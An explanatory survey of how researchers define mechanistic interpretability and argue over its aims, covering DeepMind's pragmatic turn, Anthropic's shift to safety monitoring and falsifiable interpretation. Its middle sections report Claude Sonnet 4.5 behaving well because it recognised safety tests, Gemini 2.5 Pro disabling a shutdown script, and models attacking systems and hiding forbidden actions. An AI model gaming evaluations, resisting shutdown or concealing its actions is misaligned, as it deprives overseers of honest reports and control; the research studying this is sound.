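In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". They count purely observational methods, such as visualising activations, as well as interventions. They also include work that only separates a network's features. A list of features isn't an algorithm, and they acknowledge that such work falls short of the full goal.

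Here is how the definitions apply to induction heads, depending on whether researchers have only watched where the heads attend or have also switched them off to see what changes:

| Definition | Observation only | Observation and intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Yes, if the researchers state the algorithm | Yes |
| Narrow technical | No | Yes |
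| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No | Doubtful |
| Complete causal pathway | No | No |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on who did the research | Depends on who did the research |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes |

The "doubtful" comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that the causal chain have no unexplained gaps. Taken strictly, this excludes induction heads for the same reason that the demand for a complete pathway does. But they accept that the right level of detail depends on what someone wants to do with an explanation. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate gaps that would be unacceptable in a safety guarantee. Their definition is more useful for excluding surrogates and correlations than for deciding when a partial explanation is complete enough.

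They admit that the model-level condition reflects how the field happened to develop and leaves out much of what AI systems do. If several models work together and use tools, explaining each network may not explain the behaviour of the group.

The loose use of the term also makes the research hard to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a large database of academic papers and found 960 results from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning", but 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". The second search missed blog posts and any paper that didn't use the phrase. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone also returned unrelated papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers write about mechanisms too.

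### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a network has a single ideal explanation, in terms of the structure it has learned. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should question that assumption. Biologists explain an animal by its organs, its cells or its molecules, and each of these levels can be mechanistic. One explanation may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step, while another explains how the firing happens. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each way of dividing a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene for their particular purpose.

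On this view, a larger sparse autoencoder's splitting of one feature into several isn't necessarily a failure. The argument works well for splitting, but not for every oddity. For example, a feature labelled "starts with S" that stays inactive for "short" leads to wrong predictions whatever level of detail someone prefers.

Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" for two things. Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the part of the system that carries the information, from its *content*, what the information is about. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in Claude's activations and the content is the bridge.

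The distinction between vehicle and content clarifies some disputes about neurons. Everyone agrees on the vehicle, the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars. Cammarata and earlier researchers disagree about its content, which could be cats and cars or a shape they share. Philosophers have long debated what determines content, and the answer matters for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron. That neuron represents two unrelated things if judged by what activates it, but a single name if judged by what it adds to the output.

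Lie detection raises similar problems. Before researchers can say that a probe detects lies, they need to decide what lying is and whether a language model has the internal states that lying requires. More accurate probes wouldn't settle either question.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Lipton had wanted researchers to state what an explanation is for, but a definition can specify what kind of explanation counts without stating its purpose. By late 2025, that purpose had become the bigger dispute. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now aimed to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well.

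The team measures progress with *proxy tasks*, tasks that researchers can attempt on today's models and that should track a longer-term goal. One example is the kind of hidden-objective test described earlier, which stands in for finding hidden aims in future AI.

Their main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on the usual safety tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The team found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing a full account of how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

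The example is impressive, but the direction is only partly understood. Nanda and colleagues mention that such a direction could contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might cause some of the bad behaviour that the subtraction appears to reveal. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out would require learning more about what the direction represents.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the model, and found that Gemini was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team therefore recommends trying simple methods first, including reading a model's reasoning, and turning to complicated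 ones only if those fail.

They gave several reasons for thinking complete reverse-engineering was out of reach. Autoencoders still leave substantial error. Models can compensate when researchers switch off a component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, so interventions give unclear results. Modern systems also act over many steps and use tools. Their overall impression is that networks have some readable structure, which explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress in understanding the tail.

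The team also offered a definition, with "mechanistic" meaning that research uses a model's internals and "interpretability" meaning that it tries to explain behaviour:

| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing induction heads | "Model internals", such as steering Sonnet 4.5 |
| Without internals | Black-box interpretability, such as reading Gemini's reasoning | Standard machine learning |

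The team used to work only on mechanistic interpretability as defined here, and now works on anything that is mechanistic *or* interpretability. So its best example of pragmatic interpretability isn't interpretability by its own definition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the name unimportant. That seems reasonable for choosing projects, but it is less helpful to outsiders, who may read about a successful intervention and assume that someone understands the model.

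### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change, shifting its focus to near-term safety work. Lindsey said this was partly a response to models' growing ability to think without writing their thoughts down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

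This weakens one part of DeepMind's case. Reading Gemini's reasoning was easy and effective in 2025, but the method works only while models write down the important parts of their reasoning. Lindsey concluded that tools for monitoring activations had become more urgent.

Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents. Its models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators often have to ask what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the situation influenced it. For Lindsey's team, then, a useful explanation helps people catch misbehaviour or trace its cause. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer only by breaking networks into components.

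### Claims that could turn out wrong

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want to use interpretability for another purpose, to evaluate how a model produces the behavior that benchmarks measure. They list three uses: fixing known faults, detecting bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, and predicting failures not yet seen. They want the claims made for these uses to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

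Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to give the doctor a gender, and uses the masculine form. Suppose one neuron causes that choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Both descriptions fit all the training data, and intervening on those sentences wouldn't show which is correct.

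Testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would show whether it detects doctors or men. If it detects doctors, it should be active for the female doctor and inactive for the male nurse, and if it detects men, the reverse should hold. The right repair also depends on the answer, because switching off a neuron that detects doctors might remove the bias, while switching off one that detects men could spoil correct translations.

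Lee and colleagues judged that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictiveness. Attention weights met none. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those, failed on prediction. They rated probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive.

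These ratings are broad judgements about whole families, and individual studies can do better. For instance, Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used circuits, which weren't one of the four families, to predict a model's mistakes. The three standards work best as questions to ask about a particular claim.

### The case for continuing to seek full understanding

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. One reader replied to Nanda and colleagues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned them by predicting their benefits. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to predict how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

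*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that pragmatic researchers compare interpretability methods with black-box methods that require fewer resources, so the research that survives is whatever performs best on the task, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The post recommends committing either to understanding the machine or to improving task performance.

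Researchers also originally hoped that understanding a model would reveal dangers in advance. They can design a proxy task only for a danger they have already imagined, and few would have thought to check how the pneumonia model treated asthma. Nanda and colleagues partly agree, since they still value autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a larger possible benefit in turning anything that machines discover into human knowledge. This depends on a conjecture they call *Explanatory Optimism*, that people can understand whatever matters in a model's behaviour. They offer no argument that it is true. Models might depend on "alien concepts" that people can't grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time. If there are many such concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers should consider doing something else. Grandmasters have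 learned from AlphaZero, which is mildly encouraging, but chess is a narrow domain with clear rules.

Researchers still disagree about whether full understanding is feasible. Cammarata thinks the outlook is far better than it seemed, because researchers can study a network's neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more cautious. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to explain. Even a correct explanation may identify one cause and miss others, which limits its value as a safety guarantee.

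Nanda and colleagues say that some curiosity-driven research should continue, though they disagree among themselves about how much the field needs. They object to pursuing it for months without a check. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, so someone who wants to understand a network for its own sake could pass the test without producing anything useful for safety.
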